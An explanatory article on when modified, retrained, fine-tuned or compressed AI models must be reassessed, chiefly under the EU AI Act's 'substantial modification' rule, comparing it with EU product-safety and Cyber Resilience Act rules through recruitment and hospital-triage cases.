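# When a modified or retrained AI model must be reviewed again

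## How AI models change after they have been reviewed

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data. The best-known kind is the large language model, which runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually test a model before they release it, and the law sometimes requires this. After release, they train it further, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or replace it with a cheaper copy, and their customers make changes of their own. Re-review is a new assessment, or a partial repeat of an old one, that becomes compulsory because something already assessed has changed. The condition that makes it compulsory is called a trigger. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, contains several triggers, and AI companies have written others into their safety policies.

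### What a review establishes

The AI Act is strictest about high-risk AI systems, which are those intended for a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, or used as safety parts of regulated products. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider, the company legally responsible for it, must complete a conformity assessment. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among other areas (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The assessment considers all of these in relation to the system's intended purpose, such as ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

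General-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, are reviewed differently, mostly by their own developers. The developer publishes the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains about 200 pages of test results and judgements based on them. One judgement is that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

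Results like these describe a particular checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment in its development. Anthropic calls its checkpoints snapshots and took most of the card's figures from the final ones. But for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, it also ran the dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained snapshots, according to a passage of its card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its launch figures describe the version OpenAI tested at the time, and that later versions may score differently.

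A finding records how one checkpoint, set up in one way, scored on particular tests. After a change, the score is still true of the old checkpoint but is only a guess about the new one. How good a guess it is depends on the change and on how close the original result was to a threshold that mattered. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain in its judgement about novel weapons, so a fairly modest gain in skill might be enough to reverse it. A model that had fallen far short of the threshold could improve more without changing the judgement.

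### The kinds of modification

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Some later changes alter those numbers and some leave them alone.

| Change | What happens | Do the weights change? | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | The provider continues training and releases a later saved copy | Yes | The provider |
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model further on additional, usually narrower, data | Yes, or a small add-on set (an adapter) joins them | The provider, a customer, or anyone who holds the weights |
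| Reinforcement-learning stage | Further training scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely | Yes | Mostly the provider |
| Distillation | A second, usually smaller, model learns to imitate the first | The second model has weights of its own | The provider, sometimes a competitor |
| Quantisation | Software stores each weight with less precision, so that the model runs more cheaply | Yes, through rounding | The provider, or a company that hosts the model |
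| Merging | Software averages or otherwise combines the weights of related models | Yes, with no further training | Developers who work with openly released weights |
| New system prompt | Someone rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | No | The provider, or a business that builds on the model |
| New tools or filters | The model gains access to a search engine or a code runner, or a separate program starts or stops blocking requests | Not in the model itself | The provider, or a business that builds on the model |

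Rules that refer to training are a poor fit for quantisation and merging, because both can change nearly every weight without any training. Distillation poses the opposite problem, because it trains a new model that is meant to behave like the old one.

Regulators would like a single number for the size of a change, and the usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a customer then fine-tunes it on 5,000 examples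 of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, that adds about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one two-millionth of the original compute. A new system prompt adds no training compute. However, experiments in which small fine-tunes undid a model's safety training suggest that the effect on behaviour need not shrink in proportion to the compute.

### The model and the system around it

The last two rows of the table concern things outside the model, and much of the law depends on where the model ends. The AI Act gives model providers and system providers separate duties but does not draw a sharp boundary around either models or systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the definitions vague about where a model ends and a system begins. Their proposed definitions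 are simple enough to apply. A model is a set of trained parameters (weights) and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the world and whatever else connects the parts.

By this test, the weights are part of the model, and so is a fine-tuning adapter, because it consists of trained numbers that are useless on their own. The system prompt, a database that the model consults, and the temperature setting that controls how random its answers are do not count as part of the model. Filters are harder to classify because some are small networks with trained parameters, while others are just lists of banned words. A rule that covers only changes to models could therefore apply to replacing one filter but not another, even if the two did the same job.

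A court has already decided a criminal case on this distinction. Sun and colleagues describe the dispute over AlienChat, a Chinese application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court found the developers at fault rather than the underlying model, because the components they had built around the model had elicited the behaviour.

Schnurr, who writes about how regulators should classify changes, distinguishes two layers besides the model and the system: safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds, and organisation, such as who oversees the system and who monitors it after sale. The table of changes in *Update Opacity* (2026) also allows for changes that involve no machine learning, such as a revised stop procedure or new instructions for use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) observe that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the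 model, while many changes after release happen in the system around it.

### Four senses of "the same model"

A rule that requires re-review when a model becomes a different one needs a criterion for whether it is still the same model. At least four such criteria are in use, and they give different results.

Two models with the same weights can perform differently if their safeguards differ. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted customers can use Mythos directly. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, notes that in Anthropic's own results Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement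 for the two models' successors, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For an earlier pair of models, Anthropic assessed how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar, since the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the shared weights, but weaker for what a customer receives, because, according to paddo, a filter in Fable 5 sent the hardest tasks to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

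A looser definition, common descent, treats two checkpoints as the same model if they come from one large training run. The European Commission's guidance relies on this definition when a provider updates its own general-purpose model. Anthropic's training also produces what the company calls a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Under this definition it counts as the same model as the released version, but nobody would accept a safety test of one as a safety test of the other.

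Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, draws a third account from the philosophy of artefacts, in which an AI system stays the same system as long as it keeps its function, the list of requirements it has to meet, and the degree to which it meets them. In one of Ferrario's cases, a hospital uses a system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to protect older patients, and adds a new kind of explanation. Accuracy holds steady and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed, but many of the clinicians think they are using a different system. The list of requirements has changed, so by Ferrario's criteria the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned for the changes in advance.

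An update can also preserve a model's purpose and performance but affect other systems that rely on its output. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one system scores the risk of surgery and a second uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on data from newer patients, under a plan declared beforehand, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But a high score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may start to perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

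A further difficulty with this third sense is that the provider writes the description. If the provider words the purpose broadly and lists few requirements, almost any updated version will count as the same system. Schnurr makes a similar point about conformity assessments, where providers can choose strategically how wide a scope to declare.

The remaining sense is observed behaviour, by which two models are the same if nobody can tell them apart in use. This is often the only sense outsiders can check, and the result depends heavily on what they happen to look at. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) gives the example of a detector that flags false statements in another model's answers. If its training has failed, it may flag nothing, in which case it behaves exactly like a working detector for as long as the answers are true.

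### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

A trigger has to identify which changes need review before anyone has reassessed them, so it relies on indirect signs such as the compute spent, the declared purpose or the score on a quick test. Any such sign will sometimes be misleading, so a trigger may require review of a harmless change or miss a dangerous one.

Needless reviews cost money and delay changes, including safety fixes. A provider that found a gap in a filter would have to leave it open until the review was over. Providers might also save up their changes for a few large releases, or leave small faults unfixed. Schnurr has a related worry about deciding when a use has become high-risk. If the threshold is low, many ordinary businesses that use a general-purpose assistant would take on the legal duties of a provider.

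A missed change to a model can harm people who had no part in training it. Choi and colleagues stress that whoever runs the training sees the failures, while those who rely on the finished model bear the errors. The old review makes this worse because people may still trust it, even though the model it assessed no longer exists. In Ferrario's hospital case, the provider had licensed the system to twelve institutions, so a single missed change could reach patients in all of them.

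Reviewing a changed model is worthwhile when p × d × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that the change has done serious damage, d is the chance that a review would catch it, H is the harm if it went uncaught, and C is the cost of the review. This is why a medical device and a recipe chatbot should not share a threshold. But the formula can't determine where either threshold should lie, because nobody knows p before the review.

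Existing conventions differ on how to treat a changed model. In *Gypscie* (2026), which describes software for managing AI models across several platforms, retraining a model on an updated dataset produces only a new version of the existing model. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for makers of medical AI, treats any modification as a new iteration, to which the team should reapply its original measures. The first convention is meant to keep applications running smoothly and the second to protect patients, which helps explain the difference.

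Repeating only part of a review takes less work, which can make the choice less stark. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an evaluator can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but statements about the model's outputs need fresh evidence once the model has changed materially. Retesting should increase with the stakes and with how opaque the change is. This seems right, but it assumes that someone can tell which parts a change has left unaffected, and the alarm system on Schnurr's ward shows how easily that assumption fails.

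### Five test changes

Five ordinary changes pull the possible triggers in different directions.

Change A is retraining by the same recipe on newer data. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer regularly retrains its recruitment model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The purpose and procedure stay the same, but Choi and colleagues found that the same procedure can produce models of very different quality. They combined nine language models with four sizes of training set and used each of the 36 combinations to train a detector of false answers 59 times, each time with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the data. In one combination most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required bar, and several did little better than a coin toss. A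 recipe with that failure rate would pass a single check about four times out of five. Even 59 successes in a row would be barely enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in twenty fails, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. The model in that combination, RoBERTa-large, is small and dates from 2019, so its failure rate is weak evidence about today's largest models. The result still shows that approving a recipe is not enough to approve every model it produces.

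In change B, a customer fine-tunes a general-purpose model on a few thousand examples, perhaps to draft letters in a law firm's house style. This makes the customer a downstream modifier, a term for anyone other than the original provider who changes the model. The added compute is tiny, as calculated above. Responsibility is harder to assign, because the provider tested a model that the customer no longer uses, and Choi and colleagues point out that a customer who supplies only training data may have no way to notice a failed run before deployment.

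In Change C, the provider adds a reinforcement-learning stage to give the model agent skills, meaning that it learns to plan and use tools over many steps with little supervision. The new model is still derived from the reviewed one and may keep the same product name, but it can now do things that nobody tested. Schnurr considers a general-purpose system that gains such abilities inside a company's information systems. The system might begin to contribute to a high-risk activity, such as selecting staff, without anyone having decided to use it for that.

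Change D adds one paragraph to the system prompt. It leaves the weights identical and uses no training compute, but it can still affect the model's behavior. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. Removing those instructions would presumably undo the improvement.

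Finally, in change E, a provider replaces the original model with a compressed copy, quantised or distilled, keeping the same name and hoping that it behaves the same way. This is a silent update, a change that users and regulators are not told about. Even if a trigger covered change E, nobody outside the company would know that the provider had met it, a problem that the other four changes need not raise. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and none of them published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one in its safety documents.

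## Substantial modification of high-risk systems in EU law

The AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be reviewed again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. A change that the provider described and assessed in advance does not count, even if it is large.

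### What the definition covers

The definition concerns systems, so it covers much more than retraining. Schnurr's list of changes that might affect compliance includes fine-tuning and distillation, but also new tools, revised system prompts, replaced filters and new arrangements for human oversight. Changes to human oversight are the most doubtful case. Oversight is one of the high-risk requirements, so an employer that stops having a person check rejected applications may well affect compliance, but it is not obvious that the employer has changed the AI system.

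It can also be unclear when a new assessment is due. Developers often test a new version on a random share of their live users, which is known as an A/B test. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr points out that an A/B test inside an existing service could be either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. If it is deployment and the change is substantial, the provider needs a new assessment before the test begins. Article 60 allows real-world testing of high-risk systems without a new assessment first, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

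The intended purpose is largely what the provider writes down. Article 3(12) defines it as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's documents. Ferrario proposes that providers state this purpose precisely enough to test and list the uses they exclude. Otherwise it is hard to show later that anyone has departed from it.

The definition also has little practical effect unless the system is classified as high-risk. A provider may decide that its system only does preparatory work for a sensitive decision and so poses no significant risk. As long as that classification stands, its customers can modify the system without becoming providers under the substantial-modification rule. Authorities can overturn a wrong classification if they notice it.

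### A new assessment, and sometimes a new provider

Under Recital 128, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, a substantially modified system counts as a new system, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. Who carries it out depends on the kind of system. A system inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, can go through the procedure in that product's own legislation. For most stand-alone systems, including those that rank job applicants, the provider repeats its own internal check. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones can require a notified body, an independent assessor.

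If somebody other than the provider makes the change, Article 25 makes that person the provider of the modified system. The same article covers systems that were not high-risk to begin with. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. Schnurr's example is a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and connects it to a template that takes a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company has not altered the chat system, but it is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It is much less clear what happens when HR staff ask an ordinary office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, but go on ranking the candidates by hand. (Companies that modify a general-purpose model, as opposed to a system, face a separate test based on training compute.)

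The original provider must give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. However, Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the modification. A provider with many customers may have no other way to find out.

### The older product rules behind it

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product safety law. The standard account is in the Blue Guide, a non-binding 2022 notice in which the European Commission explains how to apply EU product rules. Under the guide, a changed product counts as new if three conditions are met: (1) the change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; (2) the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and (3) someone makes the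 product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

Two other recent EU laws have their own definitions of substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, applies in full from December 2027.

| Rule | What the change must do | Does it matter whether the manufacturer planned for it? |
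|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | Modify performance, purpose or type, and also change the hazard or raise the risk | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation | Affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Affect compliance with the essential security requirements, or modify the intended purpose | Not in the definition itself, but Recital 39 exempts risks that the manufacturer had already considered |
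| AI Act | Affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modify the intended purpose | Yes |

The AI Act's definition is closest to the CRA's and wider than the Blue Guide's, which requires a change in both the product and the risk. Under the AI Act, a new purpose is enough, even if the new use is no more dangerous than the old one. The Act's compliance test is also broader than a test of danger, because the high-risk requirements include duties such as keeping logs. An update that switched off the logs would affect compliance without creating an immediate hazard.

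The Blue Guide is more lenient about how much of the review to repeat. Schnurr writes that a substantial modification requires a full new conformity assessment, but notes that under the Blue Guide nobody needs to repeat tests on aspects the change has not affected. Whoever made the change has to show which aspects those are. The CRA guidance goes further for outsiders who modify a product. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, if the change does not affect the security of the whole product, the modifier's duties cover only the modified part, and the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. This works for a machine with a new communications module but is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because the altered weights may contribute to every output and there is no separate part to assess.

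### Worked examples from the Cyber Resilience Act

The Commission has not yet worked through examples of substantial modification for the AI Act, but it has done so for the CRA. Its guidance of 27 July 2026 has 84 pages and 67 examples, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) by the security consultancy Schutzwerk. The guidance is not binding and covers only security. The CRA also does not apply to software that people only use through a browser, which excludes many AI services. But the CRA defines substantial modification so similarly to the AI Act that the guidance's reasoning carries over fairly well.

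The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 gives the example of a dashboard that at first only displays data and alerts from industrial machines. The manufacturer then adds functions that let the dashboard adjust the machines and restart them after a fault. The draft treats this as a substantial modification because the dashboard can now control the machines as well as monitor them. IBF Solutions' *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article for machinery makers, reports that the final version keeps the example. An AI system that used to recommend actions and can now take them has changed in much the same way.

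Small features can also be substantial modifications. In one example from the draft, a manufacturer adds a "remember me" option so that users need not log in each time. The option stores login tokens on the device, where a thief could take them, and the original risk assessment did not consider that. The draft classes this update as substantial, along with a new diagnostics feature that saves sensitive operating data without encrypting it. Schutzwerk, writing about the final text, says that small conveniences such as persistent logins and diagnostics exports can matter for this reason, and that neither the version number nor the amount of altered code determines whether a change is substantial.

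Security updates are generally not substantial modifications, since they reduce risk, but a change made for a good reason can still be one. The draft guidance gives the example of a program that encrypts files on the user's own computer. To fix a flaw, the manufacturer removes local encryption and sends all files to its own servers. This is a substantial modification because users now have a different kind of product. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission amended this part in the final guidance to add updates that materially alter data flows or open new external interfaces. An AI provider might similarly make a substantial modification if it responded to a bias complaint by routing every application through another company's fairness filter.

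Under the CRA's Recital 39, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 39*, releasing a new feature together with a security update does not affect whether the feature counts as a substantial modification.

For harder cases, the draft suggests checking whether the update opens new routes for a threat, makes new kinds of attack possible, or makes a known attack more likely or more harmful. An AI provider could adapt these checks to cover errors, discrimination and misuse instead of attacks. The provider would still need a risk assessment detailed enough to compare the update with, which may not exist for general-purpose systems because nobody has had to assess them for a particular purpose.

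### A recruitment system and its variants

Schnurr applies the AI Act's definition to a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor had it assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined profile of skills. Later the retailer's HR department also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor had never used to train or validate the model. The department adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates and recommends whether they suit the job.

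Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, and that seems right. The Act lists promotion as a separate high-risk use. The new data and the video feature may also affect accuracy and bias, so the change probably meets both tests, though either would be enough. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and have to assess it, which its HR department is probably not equipped to do.

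Schnurr then varies the case so that only one thing changes at a time, and mostly leaves the answers open.

*More job roles.* The retailer uses the unmodified system for every job it advertises, from warehouse staff to accountants. The general purpose is still recruitment, and Schnurr regards an expansion within one listed use as ambiguous. The Act's wording supports a quite strong case that the purpose has been modified, because the intended purpose includes the specific context of use and the vendor had specified entry-level retail jobs. But Article 3(23) also requires "a change to an AI system", and nobody has changed the system. The rule for systems that become high-risk through a new purpose doesn't apply, since this one was already high-risk. So a literal reader could conclude that the retailer is misusing the system without modifying it. That would be an odd result, because a system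 built to select entry-level retail staff may be quite bad at selecting accountants.

*Routine retraining* (change A) keeps the system's purpose the same but may shift performance slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor foresaw and assessed the retraining, the change is not substantial as long as the results stay within the limits the vendor set. Otherwise, the answer depends on whether a slight shift "affects" compliance.

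*Different scoring weights.* Here the HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts towards a candidate's score and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. These scoring weights are separate from the weights inside the model. The vendor built the settings page, so it evidently foresaw such changes, but it may not have assessed their effects. Suppose that with a cut-off of 70 points, 30 of every 100 younger applicants and 20 of every 100 older ones reach the shortlist, so the older applicants' success rate is two-thirds that of the younger ones. A cut-off of 60 might admit 50 younger and 45 older applicants, which nearly closes the gap. With a different spread of scores, it might admit 60 younger and 30 older applicants, which widens the gap. The retailer can't know which will happen without testing. It seems fair to treat settings as planned only within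 the range that the vendor assessed, and a careful vendor would limit the controls to that range.

*A new underlying model.* In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly affects how accurately the system predicts. Of the four variants, this is the most likely to be a substantial modification. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and replacing the model that produces the rankings is surely at least as serious. The vendor could try to keep the replacement from counting as substantial by stating in its initial assessment that it would upgrade the model from time to time, but it would be difficult to assess the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet.

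The variants give vendors a reason to make the initial assessment broad enough to cover later changes. A narrow assessment costs less at first but leaves more of the burden on whoever makes the next change, who may be the customer.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each monthly retraining lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and the provider regards a loss of more than one point as significant. If the provider compares each version with the one before, it will never find a significant loss, even though accuracy will fall by 3.6 points in a year. If it compares each version with the one it originally assessed, it will find a significant loss in the fourth month. The definition refers to the initial assessment, which favours the second method, but it also uses the singular "a change". Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, consider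 periodic reassessments of whether a series of updates has become substantial as a whole, but notes that this would add to the compliance burden.

### How much compliance must be affected

Several of these cases depend on what "affected" means. It could mean any measurable change in something the requirements cover, such as accuracy. It could mean only that the system no longer meets the requirements. Or, in between, it could mean that the modification creates or increases risks beyond those in the original assessment, so the old evidence of compliance is no longer enough.

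If any measurable shift in performance counted as substantial, nearly every update would qualify, because retraining almost always changes accuracy by some fraction of a point. Under the Blue Guide, software updates can count as ordinary maintenance if they do not affect compliance, but almost no AI updates would then fit that category. Providers would also have a reason to leave known faults unfixed, which is Schnurr's main worry about a broad reading. Schnurr's proposed criteria refer to performance that is "significantly affected", though "significantly" does not appear in the Act's definition.

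The breach reading makes the trigger for a new review depend on the result of that review, because a provider usually can't tell whether a changed system still meets the requirements until it has assessed the system again. Recital 128 also counts against this reading, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance. Its example of a change of operating system would make little sense if only breaches counted, since such a change does not normally make a product unlawful.

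The middle reading therefore seems the best of the three. It fits the Blue Guide and the CRA guidance, where the stored login tokens were enough without proof that anyone could steal them in practice. It also explains why a pure improvement would normally not count as a substantial modification. A recruitment system that became more accurate for every group would pose no risk that the provider had not already considered.

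The middle reading's weakness is that it relies on the provider's own risk assessment. The Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy and no maximum gap between demographic groups. If a provider has written that the gap should stay below three percentage points, a rise from 2.5 to 3.4 is clearly outside what it assessed. But if it has written only that it will monitor fairness, nobody can say whether the same rise is outside the assessment. A vague assessment would therefore make the trigger harder to meet. It might be better to presume that a risk is new unless the provider can show where it considered that risk.

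The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but they do not appear to have come out as of early December 2026. In June, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. They could settle much of this, although only the courts can settle what the definition means. The draft guidelines that the Commission released in May cover only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on the resulting obligations to follow later (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Those classification guidelines were more than three months late.

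### The hospital case

Ferrario argues that the Act contains a theory of what makes a system the same over time. The conformity assessment records the system's purpose and the requirements it must meet. Monitoring after sale checks whether it still meets them. A substantial modification ends the old system and begins a new one. On this account, a provider could replace every weight in a model and still have the same system, provided it did the same job to the same standard.

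Ferrario's criterion does not exactly match the Act. It determines both when a system is still the same and when it is not, while the Act states only when a system becomes new. The Act also contains no overall measure of how well a system meets its requirements, although several provisions refer to levels of accuracy and trustworthiness.

The provider of the hospital system that sorts emergency patients has a reasonable argument that the changes during the outbreak did not substantially modify it, because accuracy held steady and the system still sorts patients into high and low priority.

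The Act requires transparency and human oversight as well as accuracy, so stable accuracy alone is not enough. The provider had added explanations meant to show what would have had to be different for a patient to receive a higher priority. After a while, clinicians noticed that these explanations had become tautological across different patients and were therefore useless in conversations with families. Doctors who cannot get a meaningful explanation are also less able to oversee the system. Nothing in Ferrario's description suggests that the provider had planned for any of this before the outbreak. So even though the system's purpose is unchanged, there is a good case that the modification affected compliance and that the clinicians are right to want a new assessment. Ferrario's theory leads to the same conclusion.

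To avoid re-reviews over trivial fluctuations, Ferrario proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one overall level of trustworthiness, and reassessing the system when it drops to a lower level. A temporary decline in one quality would be tolerable if the others stayed high. This would be convenient for providers, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires a system to meet each requirement separately. In the hospital case, steady accuracy might have kept the overall level up while the explanations became useless.

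While the provider was making its updates, the hospital's own data engineers were also modifying the system through a separate interface, without the provider's oversight. If their changes were the substantial ones, the hospital became the provider under Article 25 and has to carry out the assessment. If the overnight updates caused the explanations to fail, the original provider has to carry it out. If the two together caused the failure, neither the Act nor the theory settles who is responsible. The hospital apparently had no duty to tell the provider about its changes, so there may be no shared record from which to work out the cause.

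Eleven other institutions hold licences for the same product. Ferrario observes that the Act has no rule for when two systems in use at the same time count as the same one. Such a rule would determine whether a fault found in one hospital requires action in the rest. Medical device law partly fills this gap by letting a manufacturer rely on clinical data from another device if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, have no equivalent. If each hospital's engineers have adjusted their own copy, the twelve copies may now be different systems, and assessing one would reveal little about the others.

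### Systems already on the market

None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

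Under Article 111, systems that are on the market before those dates stay outside the high-risk rules until they undergo "significant changes" in their design. However, any such system that a public authority uses must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not it has changed, according to Modulos, a seller of AI compliance software. A significant change in design is different from a substantial modification, which sends a system that has already been assessed back for another assessment.

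A separate test is necessary because an older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be no assessment that could have foreseen the change. Otherwise the two tests are meant to be similar. Recital 177 describes a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and it mentions changes in intended purpose as well as in design. But Article 111 refers only to design, and an article prevails over a conflicting recital. If a retailer started using an old recruitment system for promotions without altering it, the system would have a new purpose but the same design, and the retailer could argue that the system was still exempt.

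The provider of an older system can't point to an assessment in which it planned for routine retraining. If such retraining were a significant change in design, any model retrained monthly would lose its exemption within a month, and the exemption would have very little effect. Retraining by the same method is therefore probably not a change in design, but replacing the underlying model probably is. Medical device regulators have faced the same problem with devices certified under earlier laws. Their guidance on which software changes count as significant, which Schnurr recommends as a template for the AI Act, includes a flowchart and examples of both significant and non-significant changes.

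The arrangement gives vendors an incentive to put systems on the market before December 2027 and then leave the design alone. A vendor that later adopted a better way to reduce bias might have to bring the whole system into compliance, a duty it would not have if it left the system unchanged.

### Applying the definition to changes D and A

Change D, the extra paragraph in a system prompt, shows how little the size of a change matters. Suppose someone adds an unplanned paragraph of forty words to the prompt of an assessed recruitment system. An instruction to write shorter summaries is very unlikely to be a substantial modification. An instruction to treat gaps in employment as a sign of unreliability may disadvantage parents who took time off to raise children, and this affects compliance in much the same way as the stored login tokens did. An instruction to suggest current staff for promotion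 modifies the intended purpose. If the retailer wrote either of the last two, it would become the provider under Article 25, even if the HR employee responsible did not know about that rule.

In an ordinary chatbot, the same paragraph would usually fall outside the definition because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. It would matter under Article 25 only if it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants.

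Change A, retraining by the same recipe on newer data, does not alter the system's purpose, so the only question is whether it affects compliance. The definition depends on the results of a change, not the method. This matters because the same recipe can fail about one time in five, as it did in one of the cases that Choi and colleagues tested. If a recruitment system behaved like that, four retrained versions out of five would be routine updates and the fifth would be a substantial modification or simply a defective product, even though the provider had done the same thing each time.

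To decide whether retraining is substantial, a provider therefore has to test each new version at least well enough to see whether accuracy and the gaps between groups are still within the limits of the original assessment. Looking at its own procedure isn't enough. This testing is already a small re-review, done before anyone knows whether the law requires one. For a model that is retrained every month, the practical solution is to write the retraining, its limits and the tests for each new version into the initial assessment.

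## Changes approved in advance and review graded by the size of the change

Monthly retraining counts as a planned change if the provider wrote it into its initial assessment. Drug regulators also use planned changes, but they combine them with a graded system in which companies need permission for some changes and only have to report others. US nuclear regulators let plant operators classify most changes themselves. Language models are harder to predict than drugs or plant equipment, so it is unclear how much of this would apply to them.

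### Planned changes in the AI Act

The Act's definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes. Article 43(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, adds a separate exemption for high-risk systems that keep learning once they are on sale or in use. A change to one of these systems is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of such changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

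The exemption covers only systems that continue to learn. A recruitment system that adjusts itself after every hiring decision clearly qualifies, but one that its vendor retrains each month and sends out as a new fixed version probably doesn't, because Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That vendor can still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which isn't limited to systems that continue to learn. But the definition doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be, so a careful vendor would still write its plan to the standard of Annex IV.

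The limits set in the risk assessment still apply. In Schnurr's reading, the exemption no longer covers a self-adjusting system once it exceeds those limits, even if it learned exactly as the provider described.

For most stand-alone systems, nobody outside the company approves the plan, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews "predetermined change control plans" for AI medical devices before accepting them. The Act comes closer to outside approval when a notified body has certified the system, as can happen with biometric systems. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

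### The incentive to plan broadly

Suppose a conformity assessment costs a vendor €50,000 and the vendor expects to make six major updates over its product's life. If the initial assessment covers none of them, the vendor may have to spend another €300,000 on reassessments. If it can cover each update in advance for €15,000 of extra testing and paperwork, it spends €90,000 instead. If one vague sentence per update is enough, it spends almost nothing. The vendor therefore has a financial incentive to include many possible updates in its plan, and a stronger one to describe them vaguely.

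Broad plans can be good for safety, because a vendor that has planned for repairs to its filters can make them on the day it finds a fault. But plans like "we will update the model periodically to improve performance" are a problem because they cover nearly everything without committing the vendor to any particular result.

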